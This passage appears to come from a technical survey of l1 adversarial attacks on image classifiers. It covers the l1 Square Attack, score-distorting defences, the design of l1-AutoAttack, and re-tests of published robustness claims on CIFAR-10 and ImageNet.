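The l∞ attack can set the perturbation in a patch to plus or minus ε without changing the rest of the image. Under l2 and l1, all pixels share one budget, so once it is used up, the perturbation can grow in one place only by shrinking in another. The l2 attack therefore moves budget from one window of the image to another. Croce and Hein kept this scheme for l1 but measured all perturbation sizes in the l1 norm.

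Let ν be the current perturbation. One iteration works like this:

1. Choose two windows, W₁ and W₂, of the current patch size at random positions.
2. For each colour, add up the absolute changes inside the two windows. Add a third of whatever part of ε the whole perturbation leaves unused. The total is the budget available for that colour.
3. Set all changes in W₂ to zero.
4. In W₁, scale the existing changes to an l1 norm of 1, and add a new pattern of the same norm with a random sign for each colour. Rescale the sum so that it uses exactly the available budget.
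5. Multiply the whole perturbation by 3 and apply the exact projection onto S.
6. Query the classifier, and keep the result if the margin has fallen.

Suppose the red changes total 0.3 in W₁ and 0.5 in W₂, the windows do not overlap, and the perturbation as a whole leaves 0.3 unused. The red part of W₁ then gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9, and W₂ gets nothing. Where the windows do overlap, the shared pixels belong to W₁. (The printed listing swaps the letters for the window size and the image size in the line that draws the positions.)

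The new pattern has two centres, one in each half of the window, with opposite signs. The change is largest at each centre and falls off in rings without reaching zero. In a window 7 pixels wide, the values before scaling are about 1.42 at a centre, 0.42 one pixel away, then 0.17 and 0.06. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful l2 perturbations tend to be large on a few pixels and slight elsewhere. In their tests of the l2 attack, a single centre was only slightly worse, averaging 650 queries instead of 616. Giving each coordinate its own random sign raised the average to 1,050.

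Step 5 is new in the l1 version. The original attack puts each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the box. Croce and Hein report that this worked poorly for l1, probably because of the complicated shape of S, though they give no figures. Tripling the perturbation before an exact projection makes the perturbation sparser.

Take four coordinates with changes ν = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and a budget of 1. Tripling gives (1.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The amount λ that the exact projection subtracts from every change is 0.5 here:

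| Change before tripling | Tripled | Room | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The step reduces the number of changed coordinates from four to two, and the perturbation still uses the whole budget. Without the tripling, ν would have stayed the same, because it already fits both the budget and the box. The step removes every change of at most λ/3, which is about 0.17 here. In the two-centred pattern, it is most likely to remove the faint outer rings.

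Because step 5 acts on the whole perturbation, it can also change coordinates outside both windows, which the l2 version does not. In the text, Croce and Hein describe tripling only the patch, but their algorithm listing triples the whole perturbation. They tested no factor other than 3.

### Stronger than other black-box attacks, usually weaker than l1-APGD

Square Attack was much faster than its rivals in its original norms, l∞ and l2. On the ImageNet network from the shape comparison, the l∞ version needed 73 queries on average. SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient, needed 129, and Bandits, which estimates the gradient from score differences, needed 727. In l2, whether Square Attack also succeeded more often depended on the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it failed on 0.7% of images when any mistake counted as a success, against 6.8% for Bandits. On another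 network, where the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, Square Attack failed on 33.5% and Bandits on 24.5%.

Croce and Hein had few comparable l1 attacks to test Square Attack against. Earlier researchers had tested l1 robustness with Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues built for l0. It starts from a misclassified image and greedily restores coordinates to their values in the original image as long as the result stays misclassified. ZO-ADMM, by Zhao and colleagues, minimises the size of the perturbation without access to gradients. Its l1 version had published results only for handwritten digits and no public code, so Croce and Hein adapted the l2 version and tuned its settings.

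They ran the three attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 12, with 5,000 queries each for Square Attack and ZO-ADMM. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the four classifiers used to test SLIDE's update size, with a single run of l1-APGD for comparison.

| Classifier | No attack | ZO-ADMM | Pointwise Attack | Square Attack | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l2 attacks | 89.1 | 85.9 | 70.5 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
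| Trained against l1 attacks | 87.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Trained against l∞ attacks | 88.7 | 69.3 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| Masked gradients | 79.4 | 78.5 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 41.4 |

Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack on all 12 classifiers, beating Pointwise Attack by 7.9 to 29.6 percentage points. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers, it led by 13.2 and 12.4 points.

Neither baseline is an ideal comparison for Square Attack. ZO-ADMM usually found a perturbation that fooled the classifier but could not reduce its l1 norm to 12 within the query limit, and its creators might have tuned it better. Pointwise Attack uses only the predicted class. *RLGPA* (2026), which proposes another attack that uses only the predicted class, treats comparisons with score-based attacks as unequal because scores carry more information than a label. Square Attack's lead over Pointwise Attack may therefore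 come partly from its access to scores.

l1-APGD was much stronger than Square Attack on 11 of the 12 classifiers, by 8.1 to 23.2 points. It also used far less computation: 100 iterations take 200 passes through the network, against 5,000 for Square Attack. The exception was the classifier with masked gradients. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would have credited it with twice the robustness.

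Square Attack can also beat individual white-box attacks on classifiers not suspected of gradient masking. On an ImageNet network trained against l∞ attacks, at an l1 radius of 60, it reduced accuracy to 23.9%, compared with 34.6% for targeted FAB and 26.6% for ALMA. l1-APGD was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 6.3%.

### The first evidence on masked gradients

The l2 attack had already shown this strength on a well-known classifier of handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues trained against l∞ attacks with a radius of 0.3. Such classifiers mask their gradients for attacks in other norms, as Tramèr and Boneh had found. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it at an l2 radius of 2.5:

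| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 2.4% |

Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries. Two of them did worse than PGD, so avoiding gradients is not enough to get past the masking. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which at this radius is 2.5/28, or about 0.09, well below the 0.3 that the classifier had learned to resist. Square Attack can make large changes to a few pixels, and this classifier may be weak against such changes.

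The same paper tested two l∞ defences that penalise large or uneven logits. On images of digits, one run of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 62.4% and 70.6%. One run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% and 2.6%, about as low as PGD did with 10,000 restarts.

### Newer sparse attacks have turned to l0

Since 2021, research on black-box sparse attacks has mostly limited the number of changed pixels directly (an l0 limit). One reason, given in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), is that an l1 limit does not guarantee a sparse perturbation. *RLGPA* lists three l0 attacks that use the classifier's scores. Sparse-RS is a random search like Square Attack, while SA-MOO optimises the number and size of the changes together. BruSLeAttack is a Bayesian search that replaces pixels with those of a fixed synthetic image and uses the results of earlier queries to choose where to try next.

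*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a similar line of work, which runs from evolutionary search over single pixels to reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2026. l1-Square Attack seems to have no direct successor.

Zhong and Liu evaluate l0 robustness by pairing their gradient attack with a black-box one, much as Croce and Hein do for l1. They note that black-box sparse attacks usually need thousands of queries per image, so they are hard to use on large datasets. The original Square Attack remains a standard test for l∞. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used no other attack in their experiments because it had ranked as the strongest score-based attack in BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

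### When the scores mislead

Square Attack accepts or rejects a patch by comparing two margins, so a defender can disrupt it by distorting the scores. Rounding is the mildest distortion. If the attacker sees the margin to one decimal place, a patch that lowers it from 1.84 to 1.81 appears to change nothing, so the attack rejects it. Larger improvements are still visible, and rounding the margin cannot make the worse of two images look better.

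The defence of Fu and colleagues does reverse the order. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6 and cuts each interval into narrow bands. In alternate bands, the displayed margin is much lower than the true one and rises as the true one falls. Suppose the attack accepts an image with a true margin of 4.0 that the defence displays as 0.6. A better image, with a true margin of 3.5, is displayed as 0.75, so the attack rejects it. No positive margin below 4.0 is displayed as less than 0.6, so the attack can progress only by finding a single patch that flips the decision.

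On an ImageNet network, with an l∞ radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack left an accuracy of 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. Fu and colleagues also tried versions of the attack that sometimes accept a worse image. The best of these lowered the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%, but it is a weak attack even without the defence, where it left 58.1%. The defence never changes the predicted class, so every image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one, and the true robust accuracy of both is at most 1.6%.

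An earlier defence of this type reversed the slope of the margin within each interval, which left 73.4% accuracy under the ordinary attack. Accuracy fell to 22.2% when Fu and colleagues made the attack switch direction whenever it got stuck.

Random noise causes a different problem, because the attack accepts a new image only if its measured margin is below the lowest recorded so far. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all logits by a new random factor at every query. If the current image has a true margin of 2.0 and the factor is 0.6, the attacker records 1.2. A better image with a true margin of 1.5 is then accepted only if its own factor is below 0.8. If factors are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, this happens about 3% of the time.

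They measured the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network under several kinds of noise, with 10,000 queries, an l∞ radius of 0.05 and an l2 radius of 1:

| Defence | l∞ success | l2 success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.8% |
| Slight noise on the image | 89.8% | 32.4% |
| Noise inside the network | 70.9% | 30.8% |
| Noise on the logits | 66.2% | 26.3% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 25.3% |
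| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 9.7% |

Noise hurt the l2 attack far more than the l∞ attack. The l1 attack is closely related to the l2 attack, so it may be just as sensitive to noise, but Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this.

An attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. With 1,000 iterations, averaging ten answers per image raised the l∞ success rate from 57% to 83% under slight image noise, but only from 36% to 43% under the widest random scaling. This averaging takes ten times as many queries per iteration. Random scaling also has a simpler weakness. One factor multiplies all the logits in an answer, so it cancels when the attacker divides the margin by another gap between two logits. A search that minimised such a ratio would be unaffected by the scaling. The adaptive attack that Dashtbani and colleagues ran against their defence relies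 on averaging.

Averaging cannot remove a distortion that is the same every time. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the network's gradients to alter its output probabilities slightly. The top class stays the same, but the attacker's loss appears to slope the wrong way. Their analysis shows that a random search then accepts some harmful steps and rejects some useful ones.

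Square Attack can succeed against classifiers that use randomness. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. On CIFAR-10, at an l∞ radius of 8/255, the defence's estimated robust accuracy was 88.4% under PGD but 15.8% under Square Attack.

Distorting a classifier's scores mainly hinders attackers who don't have access to the model. Researchers who do can run Square Attack on the original logits. If the distortion doesn't change the predicted class, any adversarial image they find also fools the defended version.

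## Running the attacks together in l1-AutoAttack

Square Attack beat l1-APGD on the classifier with masked gradients and lost to it on the other 11. Someone testing a new defence does not know in advance which attack will do better. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein therefore combined the two attacks with targeted FAB into l1-AutoAttack, a fixed set with no settings to tune. They took the design from AutoAttack, which they had built in 2020 for l2 and l∞ perturbations. The original is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

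### One success breaks an image

l1-AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its members breaks it, just as PGD does with its restarts. One harmful perturbation is proof enough, and averaging the members' results would discard some of these proofs. An extra attack can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Suppose one attack breaks the first six of ten images and another breaks the last six. Each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 40%, but together they leave 0%. Two attacks with the same score can therefore be worth running together if they succeed on different images.

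The rule suits classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image. If a classifier uses randomness, some attempts succeed by luck, and counting any success would overstate how well the attacks work. When Croce and Hein tested such classifiers in 2020, they instead chose for each image the attack that did best on average over five runs.

### Two losses for l1-APGD

Two of the four members are l1-APGD, each with a different loss to maximise. The first is cross-entropy. If f_1, …, f_K are the logits at the current image and p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, then

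CE = −log p_y = −f_y + log(e^{f_1} + … + e^{f_K}),

and its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇f_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇f_k.

When p_y is close to 1, all the weights in this sum are close to 0, which is why large logits can stop PGD.

Croce and Hein introduced the other loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, to avoid this problem. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on,

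DLR = −(f_y − max_{k≠y} f_k) / (s₁ − s₃).

The numerator is the margin that Square Attack minimises. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the logits are 100 times as large.

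l1-AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the correct class:

targeted DLR = −(f_y − f_t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target had the third-highest logit, because the numerator and denominator would be equal in size. The attack would then have no direction to follow. In the example, targeting the class with a logit of 1 gives a loss of −4/4.5, or about −0.89, with the new denominator, and this loss can increase.

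Resistance to scaling does not by itself explain why DLR helps, because l1-APGD uses only the signs and ranking of the gradient's entries, so the plain margin would also guide it equally well at any ordinary scale. DLR's denominator also changes the gradient's direction, favouring images where the second class scores close to the first and the third scores far lower. In l∞ tests on 43 classifiers, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain margin and 48.5% with untargeted DLR. On individual classifiers, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein did not report this comparison for l1.

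Targeting several classes in turn strengthened the attack further. On 35 of 36 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR. However, each target needs its own run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes an untargeted attack that starts with cross-entropy and needs less computation, and reports that it is almost as effective as the targeted one.

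### The recipe

| Member | Runs | Length of each run | Most passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | 5 | 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| l1-APGD, targeted DLR | 5 | 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 iterations | 2,250 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is 9,250 passes through the network. FAB's share is based on Croce and Hein's 2021 count of 2.5 passes per iteration; their 2020 count of three would raise FAB's share to 2,700 passes. Both l1-APGD attacks use the multi-ε version, which starts with larger radii.

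In a slightly modified copy of the code on Hugging Face, each of the five targeted DLR runs aims at a different wrong class. The l2 and l∞ versions also run APGD ten times, but they use cross-entropy for one run and targeted DLR for the other nine.

The code runs the attacks in the order of the table and passes only the unbroken images to the next attack. Apart from random variation, the final score is the same as if every attack had run on every image. This saves the most computation on weak classifiers. If l1-APGD leaves 5% of 1,000 images unbroken, FAB starts with only 50.

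### Single attacks on a small budget

Croce and Hein first compared the attacks one by one, on 1,000 images for each of 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They had trained one of the classifiers themselves against l1 attacks. Three others resist l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together: one from Madaan et al. and two, AVG and MSD, from Maini et al. Maini et al. trained AVG on the average loss of three separate attacks, and MSD on a single attack that picks the most damaging of three steps at each iteration. Augustin et al., Engstrom et al. and Rice et al. each trained one classifier against l2 attacks. Kim et al., Carmon et al., Engstrom et al., and Xu and Yang each trained one against l∞ attacks. The last is the masked classifier of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng.

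Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except that EAD ran for nine times as many and B&B had ten extra forward passes. l1-APGD used the cross-entropy loss. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a radius of 12.

| Classifier | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | Targeted FAB | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein (l1) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| Madaan (all three norms) | 55.3 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
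| Maini, AVG (all three norms) | 51.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 50.4 |
| Maini, MSD (all three norms) | 51.6 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 49.7 |
| Augustin (l2) | 48.9 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 42.1 | 50.4 | 37.1 |
| Engstrom (l2) | 40.3 | 46.4 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Rice (l2) | 37.7 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| Kim (l∞) | 26.7 | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 32.4 | 18.9 |
| Carmon (l∞) | 25.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 31.1 | 13.1 |
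| Xu and Yang (l∞) | 20.1 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 14.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 |
| Xiao (masked gradients) | 44.9 | 74.5 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 41.4 |

l1-APGD was the strongest on every classifier but the masked one. Its lead over the next attack was small, 0.5 to 1.4 points, on the four classifiers whose training included l1 attacks, and 3.8 to 5.3 points on the other seven. B&B usually came second. At a radius of 16, which Croce and Hein tried only on the four most robust classifiers, l1-APGD again came first, 0.4 to 4.1 points ahead of B&B.

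Targeted FAB did worse than SLIDE on all 12, but it had only one run here, and so only one target class.

The attacks also differ in speed. In the timing test where l1-APGD took 27 seconds, targeted FAB took 32, EAD 105 and B&B 149.

### Against five other attacks together

For a harder comparison, Croce and Hein gave the other attacks more computation and again counted an image as broken if any of them broke it. The five attacks were SLIDE and B&B, each with ten runs of 100 iterations, ALMA with 1,000 iterations, EAD with 9,000, and Pointwise Attack.

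| Classifier | Five others, ε = 12 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 12 | Five others, ε = 8 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein (l1) | 59.7 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Madaan (all three norms) | 51.8 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Maini, AVG (all three norms) | 47.3 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Maini, MSD (all three norms) | 46.8 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Augustin (l2) | 31.9 | 31.0 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
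| Engstrom (l2) | 27.1 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| Rice (l2) | 23.7 | 24.0 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
| Kim (l∞) | 15.1 | 15.1 | 31.4 | 30.1 |
| Carmon (l∞) | 8.5 | 8.3 | 22.6 | 21.1 |
| Xu and Yang (l∞) | 6.9 | 7.6 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| Xiao (masked gradients) | 20.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 22.4 |

At radius 12, l1-AutoAttack did better on seven classifiers, tied on one and did worse on four. On those four, it was behind by 0.1 to 0.7 points, or one to seven images out of 1,000, and most of its leads were just as small. At radius 8, it did better on nine classifiers and tied on three.

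On Croce and Hein's own classifier, B&B alone lowered accuracy to 59.9%, slightly further than the full l1-AutoAttack, which lowered it to 60.3%. They had trained this classifier with l1-APGD and suspect that it had adapted slightly to that attack. At this radius, B&B was at most 2.2 points behind l1-AutoAttack on every other classifier except the masked one, where it left accuracy at 59.3%.

Croce and Hein point out that l1-AutoAttack had less than half the combined budget of the other five attacks. This is correct, but the comparison favors l1-AutoAttack less if EAD is left out. At two passes per iteration, EAD used about 18,000 passes per image, and ALMA, SLIDE and B&B used about 2,000 each. EAD was not the strongest of the five on any of the 12 classifiers, so the pooled result might have been nearly as good without it. The other four would then have used about 6,100 passes plus Pointwise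 Attack's queries, compared with 9,250 for l1-AutoAttack.

### Larger sets of classes and images

Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on two CIFAR-100 classifiers with a radius of 12 and two ImageNet classifiers with a radius of 60. They left out Pointwise Attack on ImageNet because it was too slow.

| Classifier | Five others (four on ImageNet) | Both l1-APGD members | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
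| CIFAR-100, trained against l2 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, trained against l∞ | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, trained against l2 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet, trained against l∞ | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

l1-AutoAttack won twice, by 0.6 and 1.4 points, and lost twice by 0.2. B&B matched the best result on the l2-trained ImageNet classifier, but at a high price. A single run of 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images took it 3,612 seconds, compared with 254 for l1-APGD.

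### What each member adds

The next table gives the result of each member alone on CIFAR-10 at radius 12, with its full budget.

| Classifier | l1-APGD, cross-entropy | l1-APGD, targeted DLR | Both l1-APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein (l1) | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
| Madaan (all three norms) | 54.2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 51.9 |
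| Maini, AVG (all three norms) | 48.9 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 46.8 |
| Maini, MSD (all three norms) | 48.6 | 47.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 46.5 |
| Augustin (l2) | 34.7 | 34.5 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| Engstrom (l2) | 27.9 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 52.7 | 26.9 |
| Rice (l2) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 50.3 | 24.0 |
| Kim (l∞) | 17.0 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 36.0 | 15.1 |
| Carmon (l∞) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 8.3 |
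| Xu and Yang (l∞) | 9.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 17.7 | 32.0 | 7.6 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 6.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| Xiao (masked gradients) | 32.2 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 78.6 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

One of the two l1-APGD attacks was the strongest single attack on every classifier except the masked one. The version with the targeted DLR loss was stronger on six classifiers, the cross-entropy version was stronger on three, and they tied on two. Combining them helped even when their scores were almost equal. On the classifier of Augustin and colleagues, robust accuracy was 34.7% and 34.5% under the separate attacks but 31.1% under both together, so each must have broken some images that the other missed. Some of that gain may come from using ten runs instead of five, as Croce and Hein did not test ten runs with a single loss.

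Targeted FAB and Square Attack added almost nothing on the 11 unmasked classifiers. Robust accuracy did not change on six of them and fell by at most 0.3 points on the others. In total, the two attacks broke eight images that l1-APGD had missed. At radius 8, their largest joint contribution was 0.5 points. On the masked classifier at radius 12, however, they lowered robust accuracy from 27.2% to 16.9%.

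### Are FAB and Square Attack worth keeping?

On an image that no attack breaks, these two members use almost four fifths of all the passes. Croce and Hein include them for diversity, arguing that some classifiers defeat a particular attack but another member always works well. Their 2020 tests on 49 classifiers, under l2 and l∞, support this. Targeted FAB was the strongest member on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and Square Attack was strongest on eight of nine classifiers for handwritten digits. APGD with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind the best member. Targeted DLR was the most dependable and was always less than 12 points behind.

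The l1 results do not support FAB's inclusion in the same way. FAB was never the strongest attack in the ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. It broke only eight images of the masked classifier, so it was not the safeguard against masked gradients that Croce and Hein had hoped for in 2020. Square Attack must have broken at least 95 of the 103 extra images there. FAB's budget would allow about 11 more runs of l1-APGD, but nobody has tested whether those runs would break more images than FAB does. FAB remains useful for measuring robust accuracy across a range of radii, but l1-AutoAttack reports it at only one.

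Later researchers have often dropped some of the attacks to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective, and kept Square Attack and both forms of APGD. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (2021), Croce and Hein themselves used only the two APGD attacks because they had to test very large networks in three norms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used the full set for most of its results, including l1 at a radius of 75. For some large experiments it used only a short APGD attack with targeted DLR, which gave results within roughly 1 to 2% of the full set's.

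Croce and Hein justified their shortcut only for adversarially trained classifiers, where APGD had already proved accurate. For an unfamiliar defence, the case for Square Attack is much stronger than for FAB. Square Attack also runs last, so it breaks only images that the gradient attacks missed, and a large number of them suggests masked gradients.

AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers shows the risk of relying on gradient attacks alone. The documentation published with the code (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists only two attacks for such classifiers, both gradient-based. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that these can be ineffective when gradients are masked. The networks in that study were fully differentiable and had none of the components that usually cause masking, so inspecting their design would not have revealed the problem.

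## Testing published claims of l1 robustness

Croce and Hein attacked 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2021. The developers of five of these had published l1 robust accuracies at radius 12, ranging from 53.0% to 81.18%. l1-AutoAttack reduced these figures to between 7.6% and 51.9%, and the two classifiers with the highest published accuracies were the two weakest.

### Matching the conditions of the claim

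Checking such a claim takes five steps:

1. Obtain the trained classifier itself, because a copy trained from the same code can behave differently.
2. Use the norm and radius of the claim, on the same pixel scale.
3. Measure the accuracy on the test images without an attack, and compare it with the published value.
4. Run the ensemble at the claimed radius and at one or more others.
5. Compare the result with the published figure, and look for signs that an attack failed.

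It is easy to get the pixel scale wrong. Some papers give the l1 radius on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, where 2,000 equals about 7.84 on the 0-to-1 scale. Many networks also rescale their input, typically dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If an attack measures its budget after this step, a radius of 12 corresponds to only about 3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

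The radius used in a published test can be unclear. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, gave the radius of their l1 tests as 2,000/255, or about 7.8. When Croce and Hein asked them about it, they learned that the reported robust accuracy of 55.0% was for radius 12. Without that answer, readers would naturally have compared it with the 60.6% that l1-AutoAttack found at radius 8, and the classifier would have seemed more robust than claimed.

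Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images. If the true robust accuracy is about 50%, a random sample of that size gives a figure within about 3 percentage points of it 95% of the time. A gap of 2 points between a published figure and a re-test on different images may therefore be due to the choice of images alone.

The attack code needs checking too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attack implementations on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the combined best result of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

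### Gaps of 3 to 7 points

The table compares the published figures with two of Croce and Hein's results, in per cent. SLIDE had ten runs.

| Classifier | Published | SLIDE | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan | 55.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Maini, AVG | 54.0 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Maini, MSD | 53.0 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Kim (retrained) | 81.18 | 19.9 | 15.1 |

Madaan and colleagues had used two versions of PGD (one of them SLIDE), EAD, and an attack that adds random black and white pixels. The gap of 3.1 points is small enough that it could be sampling error. But SLIDE left accuracy at 55.1% on Croce and Hein's images, almost exactly the published figure, so the stronger attacks probably account for the gap.

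A later version of the same paper reports 65.4% robust accuracy at radius 7.84, averaged over three training runs. EAD reduced accuracy to 79.3% in that test, but to 62.6% at radius 8 when Croce and Hein ran it. The radii are nearly equal, and both groups took EAD from Foolbox. They may not have attacked identical networks, but a difference of almost 17 points suggests that the attack's settings mattered a great deal.

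Maini and colleagues tested more carefully than most. They attacked the first 1,000 test images with their own l1 version of PGD, random black and white pixels, and Pointwise Attack, using ten restarts for each. On the AVG classifier, PGD alone lowered accuracy to 54.0%, the same as all three attacks combined, while the other two left it at 80.7% and 77.0%. On MSD, adding the other two attacks to PGD lowered accuracy only from 53.4% to 53.0%. The published l1 figures therefore depended almost entirely on one gradient attack, which had both of the faults that Croce and Hein later identified.

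The re-test also affects the main claim for MSD, an accuracy of 47.0% against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together. Accuracy against all three cannot exceed accuracy against any one of them, so it is at most the 46.5% measured with l1-AutoAttack. The difference is only five images in 1,000, but nobody had yet re-tested the other two norms, which could lower the accuracy further.

### Gaps of more than 50 points

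The last two rows of the table have a different explanation. SLIDE, which was available before either paper appeared, lowers both figures by more than 45 points, so the original tests were weak even for their time.

Xu and Yang (2020), in *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, trained their classifier against l∞ attacks and tested it under l1 with 50 steps of PGD at step size 1.2. Under l∞ they also ran AutoAttack, which lowered the measured robust accuracy from 52.89% with PGD to 47.71%. AutoAttack had no l1 version yet, so they could not check the l1 figure of 59.63% in the same way.

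One possible cause is that the attack changed too many coordinates in each step. In Croce and Hein's tests, SLIDE left this classifier with 18.2% accuracy when it changed its usual 1% of the coordinates, but with 58.2%, close to the published figure, when it changed 10%. Xu and Yang report only the number and size of the PGD steps, so this explanation remains a guess.

Earlier work could have raised doubts about the 59.63% figure, because Maini and colleagues had reported 16.0% for their own l∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at the same l1 radius. A new classifier with the same kind of training might do better, but an improvement this large is surprising for a norm that played no part in its training.

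Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested l1 robustness with PGD alone and reported 81.18%. They could not share their classifiers for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained new ones with the published code. Their retrained version of the classifier with the best l1 figure matched the original's l∞ robust accuracy, but its accuracy without an attack was 81.9% instead of 91.34%. The 81.18% and 15.1% figures therefore come from two different networks.

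The original paper allows another check that needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues also attacked the same classifier with l2 perturbations of size 0.25 and measured a robust accuracy of 70.75%. The l1 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its l2 norm, so on CIFAR-10 these perturbations have an l1 norm of at most 55.4 × 0.25, or about 13.9. The robust accuracy at an l1 radius of 13.9 is therefore at most 70.75%. If the figure of 81.18% at radius 12 were right, accuracy would have to drop by more than 10 points between 12 and 13.9, after dropping by only 1.9 points between 7.84 and 12.

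Even that assumes the worst case, in which the l2 attack changes every coordinate by the same amount. If the changes followed a bell curve around zero, their l1 norm would be about 11.1, so the l2 attack's successes would already fall within the l1 radius of 12. The published figure was almost certainly too high, even if we disregard the retrained copy.

### k-winners-take-all

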